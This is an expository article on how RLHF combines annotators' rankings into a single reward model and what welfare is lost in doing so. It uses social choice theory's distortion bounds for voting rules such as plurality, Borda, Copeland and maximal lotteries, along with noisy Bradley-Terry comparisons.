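# Pooling annotators' rankings into one training target, and the welfare lost in doing so

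## How annotator rankings become one training target

A large language model is first trained to predict text. At that stage it often ignores instructions or makes things up, so developers train it further on human preferences. They show people several answers to the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

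Annotators, the people who compare the answers, often disagree. RLHF still needs one score per answer, so it has to combine their preferences. A finding from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, is that a procedure that works from rankings alone can choose options that serve people badly on average, because a ranking shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. Distortion measures how badly such a procedure can serve people in the worst case.

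### From five rankings to one model

For example, five annotators might rank three answers, A, B and C, to the same prompt. Three rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

Developers begin by turning such judgements into pairwise comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, people picked the best of four answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. Their roughly 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36. The five annotators in the example supply three comparisons each. A beats B three to two, A beats C three to two, and B beats C five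 to none.

Next comes the reward model, a function that gives every answer a single number $r$. Developers fit it by looking for the scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible, on the assumption that

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a large lead gives a probability close to one. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$ over all comparisons. Only differences count, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The reward model is a neural network (that of Ouyang and colleagues had 6 billion parameters), so it can score answers that nobody has compared.

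If each of the three answers in the example can take any score, the best fit puts A at 0, B at about 0.31 and C at about −1.24. B scores highest, although three of the five annotators prefer A to B, because B never comes last and wins every comparison with C, while two annotators rank A last. One score per answer cannot reproduce all three pairwise tallies, and the fitted scores misstate the one between A and B. They imply that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when 40% do.

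None of the five annotators gave the resulting order, B then A then C. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted scores as the utility function of a "mythical" representative user. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the usual justification for fitting such scores is that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a shared truth. This assumption is plausible for arithmetic but much less so where people want different things.

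The last step is to train the language model against the scores. For any prompt the model defines a probability distribution $\pi$ over answers, and training shifts probability towards answers with high reward. Left to run freely, it would put all the weight on the top-scoring answer and would exploit any error in the reward model along the way. Developers therefore keep the model near its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

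$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on answers that the reference model rarely gives. If the reference model splits evenly between two answers and the trained model always gives one of them, the divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the trained model always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand times, the divergence is about 6.9.

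A KL limit caps this distance. Developers more often subtract a penalty, some weight $\lambda$ times the divergence, but Gölz and colleagues prove that the two versions are equivalent, in that every penalised solution is also the solution under some cap. (Ouyang and colleagues write β for the penalty weight, a letter that Gölz and colleagues use for something quite different.) With a penalty, the ideal trained model has a simple form:

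$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}.$$

If the reference model gives A, B and C equal chances and $\lambda = 1$, the trained model answers B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it answers B about 95% of the time. The smaller $\lambda$ amplifies the effect of B's 0.31 lead in score, which came from an imperfect fit. Halpern and colleagues warn in general terms that pooling errors that look minor in the scores can have large effects on what the model produces.

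### Order and intensity

Whether B was the right answer to favour depends on something that the rankings leave out. Economists call it utility, a number for how much a person gains from an option. For $n$ people with utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$, the average utility of an answer is

$$\mathrm{AvgUtil}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x).$$

It is also called utilitarian welfare. Some authors use the sum instead of the mean, which does not change any ratio between options.

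Suppose the three annotators who rank A first value it at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the other two value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. Then A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.94, so B is the best answer. Now suppose instead that the first three value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, and that the other two hardly care, valuing B at 0.1, C at 0.05 and A at 0. A still averages 0.6, but B averages 0.1. All fifteen comparisons are the same in both cases, so a reward model trained on them would be the same too. It would favour B, which in the second case is worth a sixth as much as A.

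Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, give a starker example with 100 people and two options. Fifty people value $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0. The other fifty value $a$ at 0 and $b$ at 100. The rankings are tied, yet the average utility of $b$ is 50, a hundred times the 0.5 average of $a$. A rule that must pick one winner from the rankings alone has no basis for choosing $b$. If its tie-break favours $b$, swapping the sizes of the two groups' utilities makes $a$ the better option but leaves the rankings unchanged, so the rule still picks $b$. If the utility of 100 were a million instead, the better option's average would be a million times the other's.

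Tossing a fair coin does better than either fixed choice. Its expected average utility is 25.25, slightly more than half that of $b$. This is one reason randomised rules matter so much in the theory.

Restricting the utilities also reduces the possible welfare loss. In their survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) give a tied example in which each person's utilities sum to 1. Half the people slightly prefer $a$ but value both options at about 1/2, while the other half value $b$ at 1 and $a$ at 0. Choosing $a$ then gives about a third of the total utility of choosing $b$. The restriction helps because it assumes that no group has far more at stake than everyone else, but Flanigan and colleagues doubt that this assumption is reliable in real decisions.

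Anshelevich and colleagues argue against asking people for their utilities directly, because ranking options is far easier than putting numbers on them and people may not know their own numbers. Averaging utilities also requires everyone's to be on the same scale, so that a 100 from one person means a hundred times the gain of a 1 from another. The framework assumes this common scale, since comparisons made by each person separately cannot establish it.

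Average utility is also only one of several standards. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but many would favour the first.

### Distortion as a worst case

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced distortion, with software agents in mind as the voters. For a rule $f$ that turns rankings into a choice, the definition is

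$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{u}\ \frac{\max_x \mathrm{AvgUtil}(x)}{\mathrm{AvgUtil}\big(f(\text{rankings produced by } u)\big)}.$$

For a given rule and set of utilities $u$, everyone ranks the options by their own utilities, and the rule makes its choice from those rankings. The fraction is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of that choice. The supremum is the fraction's largest value over all possible sets of utilities. A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average, while a distortion of 3 guarantees at least a third of it. An example from Flanigan and colleagues shows that a deterministic rule has unbounded distortion when utilities are unrestricted.

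Distortion is defined by the worst case because nobody observes $u$. Many utilities fit the same rankings, and averaging over them would require knowing how likely each one is. A worst-case bound does not require this knowledge, but it is pessimistic. A rule with a distortion of 10 might choose the best option nearly every time, so its loss in ordinary use has to be measured.

The ratio also depends on where zero is set. Adding 100 to every utility in the fifty–fifty example raises the averages to 100.5 and 150. The rankings and the gap between the options stay the same, but the ratio falls from 100 to about 1.5. Distortion figures make sense only when utilities are non-negative and zero stands for an option worth nothing to the person.

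### The rules that researchers compare

The rule $f$ could be any method of voting, and a handful of methods recur throughout the research.

- Plurality chooses the option that the most people rank first.
- The Borda count gives an option points for its position on each ballot. With $m$ options, first place earns $m-1$ points, second place $m-2$, and last place none. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives an equivalent definition: count how many pairwise comparisons each option wins across all voters.
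- A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a majority vote between the two. There may not be one.
- The Copeland rule chooses the option that wins the most of these pairwise majority votes.
- Maximal lotteries returns a random mixture of options. Draw one option from this mixture and another from any rival mixture, and on average people prefer the first at least as often as the second.

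In the example with five annotators, A is the plurality winner with three first places. It also beats both B and C by three to two, so it is the Condorcet and Copeland winner, and maximal lotteries gives it all the probability. The Borda count gives B seven points, A six and C two, so B wins. The fitted reward model also put B first, because under idealised conditions reward-model fitting orders answers by their Borda scores. Neither A nor B is certain to be the better answer, since B was better under one of the two sets of utilities considered earlier and A was better under the other.

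A lottery can be useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a different group of three annotators ranks the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two out of three annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. There is no Condorcet winner, and all three answers tie under plurality, Borda and Copeland. Maximal lotteries gives each answer a probability of one third.

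### Noisy comparisons and what they reveal

So far every person has ranked options strictly by utility, so that a preference by a hair looks the same as a preference by a mile. Real choices are less regular. People asked to choose between two nearly equal answers may well go either way. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into an assumption about each annotator $i$:

$$P(i \text{ prefers } x \text{ to } y) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i(x) - u_i(y))\big).$$

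The formula has the same form as the one used to fit a reward model, but it gives each person their own utilities instead of assuming one set of scores for the whole population. β sets how reliably people's comparisons follow their utilities. Choices become random as β approaches zero, and as β grows, people approach the perfectly consistent voters of the classical theory. Gölz and colleagues keep utilities between 0 and 1, which gives β a definite meaning.

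At β = 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 prefers the better one 99.3% of the time. If the utilities differ by 0.2, the figure is 73%, and if they differ by 0.01, it is 51%. In the fifty–fifty example, rescaled to fit the range, supporters of $a$ value it at 0.01 and supporters of $b$ value it at 1. The supporters of $a$ then choose almost at random, while the supporters of $b$ almost always choose $b$, so $b$ wins about 74% of all comparisons instead of tying. The comparisons now carry some information about intensity, because people with weaker preferences choose less consistently. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) applies the same idea to voting rules in general, on the grounds that real-world voting is probabilistic.

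The information is incomplete because the logistic curve flattens out. At β = 5, a utility difference of 1 is five times a difference of 0.2, but it moves the choice probability only about twice as far from one half. Suppose 30% of people value $b$ at 1 and $a$ at 0, and 70% value $a$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 0. Then $a$ wins 51% of the comparisons, although $b$ has more than twice its average utility (0.30 against 0.14). Collecting more comparisons would not correct this ranking.

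If one person compared the same two answers many times, with independent noise each time, we could in principle infer the difference in that person's utilities from how often they chose each answer. Pooling makes this impossible when each comparison comes from a different, unidentified person. An even split could come from a population in which everyone is indifferent or from two equal camps with strong, opposite preferences, and as Halpern and colleagues note, a single comparison per annotator cannot distinguish these cases.

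### Where the analogy with elections gives way

In standard voting theory, each member of a fixed group ranks every candidate on a short list, and one candidate wins. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, describe how training a language model differs from this.

The options to be ranked are effectively unlimited, since they include every possible answer to every possible prompt. Each annotator judges a small sample of them, and only a few annotators judge any given answer. The InstructGPT reward model, for example, drew on 33,000 training prompts. The annotators may not resemble the people who will use the model, and there is no guarantee about which annotators judge which answers. The aim is also to learn a function that can score answers nobody has seen yet, which is like asking an election to rate candidates who have not yet stood.

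Dai and Fleisig conclude that distortion does not transfer directly. A worst case over all hidden utilities is reasonable when there are few options, complete ballots and no noise. With sparse, noisy comparisons over an endless set of answers, the data rule out very few possible utilities, so the definition needs more structure to be useful. One suggestion is to average over the noise in people's choices and keep the worst case for what remains hidden.

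Gölz and colleagues gave a definition of this kind a year later. They consider one prompt at a time, with a finite list of answers. Each person's comparisons follow their own Bradley–Terry model, and the number of comparisons grows without limit. Annotators are anonymous and may contribute only one comparison each, so it is not possible to sort them into groups and fit a reward model to each group. This set-up isolates the loss due to pooling. It leaves out the errors a reward model makes when it extends its scores to new prompts and answers, so a real system could do worse than the theorems allow, even if all their assumptions about annotators held.

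The output is also now a probability distribution over answers, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. The distribution's average utility is the expected value of an answer drawn from it. A randomised rule is awkward to introduce in politics, but a language model already produces its answers by chance. Gölz and colleagues also change the benchmark, comparing the trained model with the best distribution within the same KL limit. If an excellent answer is so rare in the reference model that no permitted training could make it common, its absence does not count towards the distortion.

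## Worst-case theorems for voting on full rankings

Suppose every person ranks every option without error. No developer has data that good, but under this assumption, any welfare a voting rule loses must come from what rankings leave out, which is how strongly people prefer one option to another. The size of this loss and the choice of best rule both depend on what else we assume about utilities.

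### Unrestricted utilities

With unrestricted utilities, every deterministic rule has unbounded distortion, as the fifty–fifty example showed. This result goes back to Procaccia and Rosenschein. Randomised rules do better, but the improvement is rather trivial. *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) considers $m$ options, each of which is somebody's first choice. Whatever lottery a rule uses, some option gets a probability of at most $1/m$. If one supporter of that option values it enormously and nobody values anything else much, the rule's expected average utility is about $1/m$ of the best achievable.

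Choosing an option uniformly at random guarantees that same fraction without using the ballots. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) concludes that rankings carry little information about average utility unless the underlying utilities are restricted.

### Utilities that sum to 1

Worst-case theorems usually require each person's utilities to sum to 1 across the options. Boutilier and colleagues think of this as giving everyone an equal pool of points to distribute, so nobody gains influence by caring more about everything.

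With $m$ options, plurality's distortion is now guaranteed to be at most $m^2$. Anshelevich and colleagues sketch the short proof. At least $1/m$ of the voters rank the plurality winner first. Each of them values it at $1/m$ or more, since a person's favourite is worth at least that person's average. The winner's average utility is therefore at least $1/m^2$, and no option can average more than 1, which gives the bound. Caragiannis and co-authors later proved that no deterministic rule can improve on this order of growth.

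An example with four options shows how plurality loses so much. Four equal groups vote as follows.

| Share of people | Ranking | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Utility of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | a, b, c, d | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/4 | b, a, c, d | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | c, b, a, d | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1/4 | d, b, a, c | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 1/16 | 9/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 |

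All four options tie on first places. If the tie-break favours $a$, plurality picks it even though its average utility is 1/16 and that of $b$ is 9/16, a ratio of 9. The supporters of $a$ are lukewarm about it, and half the population has a strong second choice that plurality doesn't count. The proof that every deterministic rule loses at least order $m^2$ uses the same kind of construction with more options.

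The Borda count and the Copeland rule would both have chosen $b$ here, which beats each rival by three to one. So it looks odd that plurality should have the best guarantee. A different set of ballots explains it. Let three equal groups rank the options

- a, w, b, c
- b, w, c, a
- c, w, a, b.

Everyone puts $w$ second. It beats each of the others by two to one, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it also wins the Borda count. If everyone values their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, then $w$ has an average value of 0, while each of the others averages 1/3. The Borda count therefore has unbounded distortion. So does every Condorcet-consistent rule, meaning any rule that picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, such as Copeland or maximal lotteries.

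Plurality would pick $a$, $b$ or $c$ from these ballots, and with utilities that sum to 1, the best option could be worth at most 19/3 (about 6.3) times as much as that choice. Under this assumption, a first place is worth at least $1/m$, but a second place may be worth nothing. Plurality comes out best because it counts only the part of the ballot with a guaranteed value. Second places can still be informative, as they were in the four-group example, but they can't support a worst-case guarantee.

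Lotteries greatly reduce the loss, but Boutilier and colleagues prove that every randomised rule still has a distortion of at least $\sqrt{m}/3$ on some set of rankings. With 100 options and ten equal groups, each with its own favourite, any lottery gives at least one favourite a probability of 10% or less. If the group behind this favourite values nothing else, and everyone outside the group values all 100 options at 0.01, the favourite averages 0.109 and every other option 0.009. The lottery's expected average is at most 0.019, so the distortion is at least 5.7.

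They also describe a simple rule that comes close to this limit. Half the time it picks an option uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks one with probability proportional to its harmonic score, where a $k$-th place on a ballot earns $1/k$ points. Nobody can value their $k$-th choice at more than $1/k$, because the $k-1$ options above it are worth at least as much and each person's utilities sum to 1. An option with a high average utility must therefore have a high harmonic score, so the harmonic draw will pick it fairly often. If no option has a high score, none has a high average utility, and the uniform draw does well enough. The rule's distortion is at most $2\sqrt{m(\ln m + 1)}$, which is about 47 for 100 options, compared with plurality's guarantee of 10,000. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, credits Ebadian, Kahng, Peters and Shah with a rule that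 removes the logarithm from this bound and so matches the lower bound up to a constant.

### People and options as points in a space

Economists have long modelled elections spatially, with voters and candidates as points and each voter preferring whoever is closer. In the metric setting, a person's cost is their distance from the chosen option. Distances must obey the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Distortion becomes the average cost of the rule's choice divided by the lowest average cost of any option, and 1 is still perfect. Shah points out that costs need no rescaling to sum to 1, because the shared space already puts everyone on the same scale.

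Put $a$ at 0 and $b$ at 1 on a line. Half the people stand at the midpoint and half at $b$. Those at the midpoint are indifferent, so suppose they rank $a$ first. The ballots are then tied. Option $a$ is 1/2 away from the midpoint group and 1 away from the others, an average distance of 3/4. Option $b$ is 1/2 and 0 away, an average of 1/4. A rule that picks $a$ therefore triples the average distance. The ballots could be identical if half the people stood at $a$ and half at the midpoint, with the midpoint group ranking $b$ first, and then picking $b$ would triple it. So no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3.

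Majority support is enough to prevent anything worse. Suppose that a share $p$ of people prefer $w$ to the best option $o$, and let $D$ be the distance between the two. Everyone who prefers $w$ is at least $D/2$ away from $o$, since otherwise they would be closer to $o$. The average cost of $o$ is thus at least $pD/2$. The remaining people lose at most $D$ each when the rule picks $w$ instead of $o$, so

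$$\frac{\text{average cost of } w}{\text{average cost of } o} \;\le\; 1 + \frac{(1-p)D}{pD/2} \;=\; \frac{2}{p} - 1.$$

The bound is 3 for a bare majority and 2 for a two-thirds majority. A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so its total distance from the annotators is at most three times the minimum. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah, 2020) also uses this fact. The option $w$ that everyone ranked second could be worthless when utilities sum to 1. In the metric setting, its total distance is at most twice the minimum, because it beats each rival by two to one.

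When there is no Condorcet winner, the Copeland winner may lose to the best option in a direct vote, but it still beats or ties with another option that beats or ties with the best one. This extra step weakens the guarantee to 5. The 2015 paper that introduced the metric setting proved this bound and conjectured that a better deterministic rule could reach 3. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah later found such a rule.

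Kizilkaya and Kempe later devised Plurality Veto, a simpler rule with the same guarantee. Each option starts with one point for each person who ranks it first. People then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have points, and the last option with a point wins. In the example of the five annotators, where three ranked A, B, C and two ranked B, C, A, option A would win regardless of the order in which they took their turns.

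### Lotteries that beat the limit of 3

In the example on the line, tossing a coin between $a$ and $b$ gives an expected cost of 1/2, twice the minimum. Charikar and Ramakrishnan, and independently Pulyassary and Swamy, disproved the conjecture that a well-chosen lottery could keep the expected cost within twice the minimum in every election. Their work raised the lower bound for all randomised rules to about 2.1126.

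Getting below 3 was also hard. Random Dictatorship, which picks a person at random and adopts that person's favourite, has a distortion below 3 that approaches 3 as the electorate grows. Rules that always pick somebody's favourite cannot do substantially better, and neither can rules that use only the pairwise tallies, such as Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (Charikar and colleagues, 2023) reached 2.753 by mixing maximal lotteries with a new rule that performs well in the elections where maximal lotteries perform badly.

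The upper bound fell quickly in 2026. Frank and Ye independently reached 2.5 with an equal mixture of maximal lotteries and a randomised relative of Plurality Veto, and Shah reached 2.1441. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) proved the best bound so far, 2.1248, in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. They credit GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with the main ideas of the analysis and used a computer to verify part of the proof. Their bound is less than 0.013 above the lower bound.

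The newest rules generalise a game behind maximal lotteries, in which two players each name an option and a random person picks the one they prefer. A maximal lottery is a player's best strategy in this game. In the generalised game, one player draws several options from a lottery, the other names a single challenger, and the random person picks a favourite from all of them. Cai and colleagues prove that with two draws, the resulting lottery has a distortion of 7/3 and can be computed knowing only how often each option is the favourite within each group of three.

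This result is relevant to collecting annotations because a reward model learns from pairs. In the metric setting, no rule that uses only pairwise tallies can guarantee a distortion below 3, but a rule that counts favourites among triples can. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings that contained information about triples, then discarded it by splitting the rankings into pairs. To estimate the counts, though, they would have needed many people to rank the same answers.

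The lotteries can be complicated, and voters may want to understand how a winner was chosen. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, show that a rule can achieve distortion below 3 by some fixed margin by drawing with equal chances from a short list whose length does not grow with the number of options.

### Noisy votes in the metric setting

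The worst case on the line depends on people at the midpoint all breaking their indifference the same way. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, replace this with random choice. In their main example, person $i$ ranks $x$ above $y$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ ranks } x \text{ above } y) = \frac{d(i,y)^\theta}{d(i,x)^\theta + d(i,y)^\theta},$$

where $d$ is distance and a higher $\theta$ means less noise. With $\theta = 2$, a person who is twice as far from $y$ as from $x$ ranks $x$ higher 80% of the time. People at the midpoint now split evenly, while those standing at $b$ always vote for $b$. In a large electorate $b$ gets about 75% of the votes, and the tie that forced a factor of 3 disappears.

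Their bounds for large elections, at $\theta = 2$, put the rules in a very different order from the exact-ranking results.

| Rule | Distortion, exact rankings | Distortion, noisy rankings ($\theta = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Random Dictatorship | 3 | at least order $\sqrt{m}$ |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | at least order $m^{1/3}$ |
| Copeland | 5 | at most 2 |
| Borda | $2m-1$ | a constant, whatever $m$ is |
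| Plurality | $2m-1$ | order $m$ |

Random Dictatorship can do badly because small chances of error add up across many poor options. In this model, an option's chance of coming first on a ballot is inversely proportional to its squared distance from the voter. If one good option is at distance 0.1 from everyone and 100 poor ones are at distance 1, the good option has a weight of 100 and each poor one has a weight of 1, so half of all ballots have a poor option on top. Random Dictatorship therefore chooses an option at an expected distance of 0.55, five and a half times the minimum. Copeland chooses the good option, because it still wins about 99% of the votes against any single poor one.

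Copeland and Borda benefit from noise because they use the whole ranking, in which individual errors average out. Plurality Veto uses only the top of each ballot and the lowest option that still has points. But Borda's advantage depends on how noisy people are. Its distortion stays constant up to $\theta = 2$, but grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$ at $\theta = 4$, and as the noise vanishes, the growth approaches the $2m-1$ of exact rankings.

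These bounds apply to noise that depends on the ratio of two distances. Bradley–Terry noise instead depends on the difference between two utilities, and *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* extends this difference-based version to general utilities and full rankings.

### Odd winners and missing information

Goyal and Sarmasarkar object that the exact-ranking theory often contradicts ordinary judgement about voting rules. Random Dictatorship has a lower distortion than Copeland, 3 against 5, though few people would choose it over Copeland. The sum-to-one theory has the same problem, since it favours plurality over Borda because of cases where everybody's second choice is worthless.

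Boutilier and colleagues, who proved several of the worst-case results, call the worst-case model the least practical of the three they study. They also consider the average outcome when each person's utility for each option is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With four options, the expected utilities of a first, second, third and fourth place are then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. These are equally spaced, like Borda's 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so under this assumption the Borda count achieves the highest expected average utility of any rule, even though its distortion is unbounded.

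The assumption is also strong. If all utilities are independent, there are no camps with shared tastes and no answers that most people like. Boutilier and colleagues describe such models as unrealistic, and they prefer to sample real utilities where possible and fit a rule to them.

The best defence of the worst-case theorems is that they show what information a ballot lacks. Borda fails when second choices are worthless, so it would help to ask people how much they value their second choice. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) studies how much asking people a few questions about the utility of particular options can improve on rankings alone. According to Shah, later work by Ebadian and Shah shows that with $q$ questions per person and $m$ options, the distortion can fall to roughly $m^{1/q}$ when there are at least as many people as options. For 100 options, ignoring constants,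 that is a distortion of 10 with two questions and about 3 with four.

A short, well-chosen message from each person can even give a better worst-case guarantee than a complete ranking. Shah describes results by Mandal and co-authors for utilities that nobody reports directly. Up to logarithmic factors, a deterministic scheme needs about $m/d$ bits from each person to achieve a distortion of $d$. For 100 options and a target distortion of 10, this is on the order of ten bits. A full ranking of 100 options takes about 525 bits, and a deterministic rule that uses it still has distortion of order $m^2$ in the worst case. Group discussion may also reveal how strongly people hold their preferences, and *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) models it in the metric setting.

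This defence is convincing as advice about what to ask annotators but much weaker as a reason to prefer one rule to another, because modest noise is enough to reverse the order of the rules.

### Which assumption could fit opinions about model outputs

The sum-to-one assumption fits poorly here. It gives a person who hardly cares how a model answers a question the same total utility as one whose health depends on the answer. It also makes utilities depend on which answers are on the list. If someone's favourite answer appears in ten nearly identical versions, each can be worth at most about 0.1 to that person, and a language model can produce any number of near-duplicates. As $m$ grows, the minimum utility of a person's top-ranked answer, $1/m$, approaches zero.

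The metric assumption suits disagreements about where an answer should sit on some scale, such as how long or how formal it should be, but it fits badly when an answer matters far more to some people than to others. Suppose two recipes differ only in that one contains peanuts. For someone with a peanut allergy, one recipe is far worse than the other, so the two must be far apart in the space. By the triangle inequality, each other person's distances to the two recipes must add up to at least the distance between them. The model therefore cannot place anyone very close to both recipes, even a person without the allergy who would happily eat either.

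Cai, Frank and colleagues respond to such doubts by arguing that the space need not be a literal description. The rule uses only the rankings, not the distances, so its guarantee has to hold in every space consistent with those rankings, which they take as a sign that the rule behaves reasonably. Their argument is fair, but the guarantee still does not cover the two recipes, because no space represents everyone's costs correctly.

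Shah notes that rules designed for one assumption can perform poorly under the other, so a developer who is unsure which holds could look for a rule that does tolerably under both. In *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023), Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah construct a deterministic rule whose distortion is close to the best possible order when utilities sum to 1, and whose metric distortion is only slightly above 9. They also mention a restriction under which each person's least favourite option is worth 0 and their favourite is worth 1. This avoids the trouble with near-duplicates, since ten copies of a favourite answer can all be worth 1, but it still treats a person who hardly cares as having as much at stake as anyone else.

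Gölz and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that every utility lies between 0 and 1. This allows for people who hardly care and for people who are happy with either recipe. With exact rankings, the assumption is too weak to help a deterministic rule, because the fifty–fifty tie can be rescaled to fit that range and remains as lopsided as before. The assumption helps only when comparisons are noisy and so carry some information about how strongly people prefer one option.

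## Worst-case theorems for pooled pairwise comparisons

Under idealised conditions, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda scores, as in the example with five annotators, so theorems about the Borda count also apply to RLHF.

### Why a fitted reward model ranks answers by Borda score

Let $p(x \succ y)$ be the share of comparisons between $x$ and $y$ that $x$ wins, and suppose that every pair comes up equally often. At the best-fitting scores $r$, a small change to any one score brings no improvement, so the derivative of the training loss with respect to each $r(x)$ is zero. For the logistic function this condition becomes

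$$\sum_{y \neq x} \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) = \sum_{y \neq x} p(x \succ y).$$

The left side adds up the wins that the scores predict for $x$, and the right side adds up the wins $x$ actually had. The best fit therefore gets each answer's total right, even if it gets individual pairings wrong. With the five annotators, A won 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, a total of 1.2. The fitted scores predict 42% and 78%, which also add up to 1.2.

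Adding 1/2 to both sides, as if $x$ had tied with itself, makes the left side $f(r(x))$, where $f(t) = \sum_y \sigma(t - r(y))$ and the sum runs over all the answers. This function is the same for every answer and increases with $t$, so an answer with more total wins has a higher score $r$. Total wins are the Borda score up to a change of scale, which completes the proof.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) established this link for RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics, the matching of predicted and observed wins, to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. With no KL limit, the trained model puts all its probability on the answer with the highest score, so RLHF picks the Borda winner, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also proves. Gölz and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a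 popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same solution as RLHF in this setting.

The proof requires unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. If the two answers in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the Borda score weights each opponent by how often it is drawn.

### What a Borda ranking does to average utility

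Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Reading about it takes them a moment, but it could decide whether a poorer student can afford to go. Pooled comparisons favour leaving the information out, although including it gives higher average utility.

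Borda can also err when every majority is right. The same paper gives an example with three answers and exact comparisons.

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Answer $a$ beats both $b$ and $c$ with 60% of the vote, and $b$ beats $c$ with 90%. In each pair, the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility. But $b$'s wins add up to 1.3 (0.4 against $a$ and 0.9 against $c$) and $a$'s to only 1.2, so the reward model ranks $b$ first, even though its average utility is less than half that of $a$.

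With exact comparisons, the Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an answer with that answer's percentile among all the answers. The 60% who value $a$ at 10 have the same influence as if they valued it at 3.1. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can also be a protection, since a rule that gave full weight to extreme utilities would cater to whoever had the most extreme preferences. Halpern and colleagues write that Borda favours broadly acceptable answers, and that critics complain this rewards blandness.

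Some disagreement among annotators is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant case violates this condition because the disagreement concentrates on one piece of information. Real disputes about model outputs probably resemble that case more than uniform noise, so the size of the possible loss matters.

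### Two straight lines around the logistic curve

Gölz and colleagues answer this for people who follow their own Bradley–Terry models, share one β and value every answer between 0 and 1. As comparisons accumulate, the pooled data settle at

$$p(x \succ y) = \text{the average over people of } \sigma\big(\beta(u(x) - u(y))\big).$$

If the curve $\sigma$ were a straight line, there would be no loss. The average of a linear function is the function of the average, so the win shares would give the exact differences between the answers' average utilities. The proofs measure how far the logistic curve departs from a line.

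Take someone who values $x$ more than $y$ by an amount $d$. Their chance of choosing $x$ exceeds one half by $\sigma(\beta d) - \tfrac12$, and this excess lies between two straight lines:

$$C\,d \;\le\; \sigma(\beta d) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; S\,d, \qquad S = \frac{\beta}{4}, \quad C = \sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12.$$

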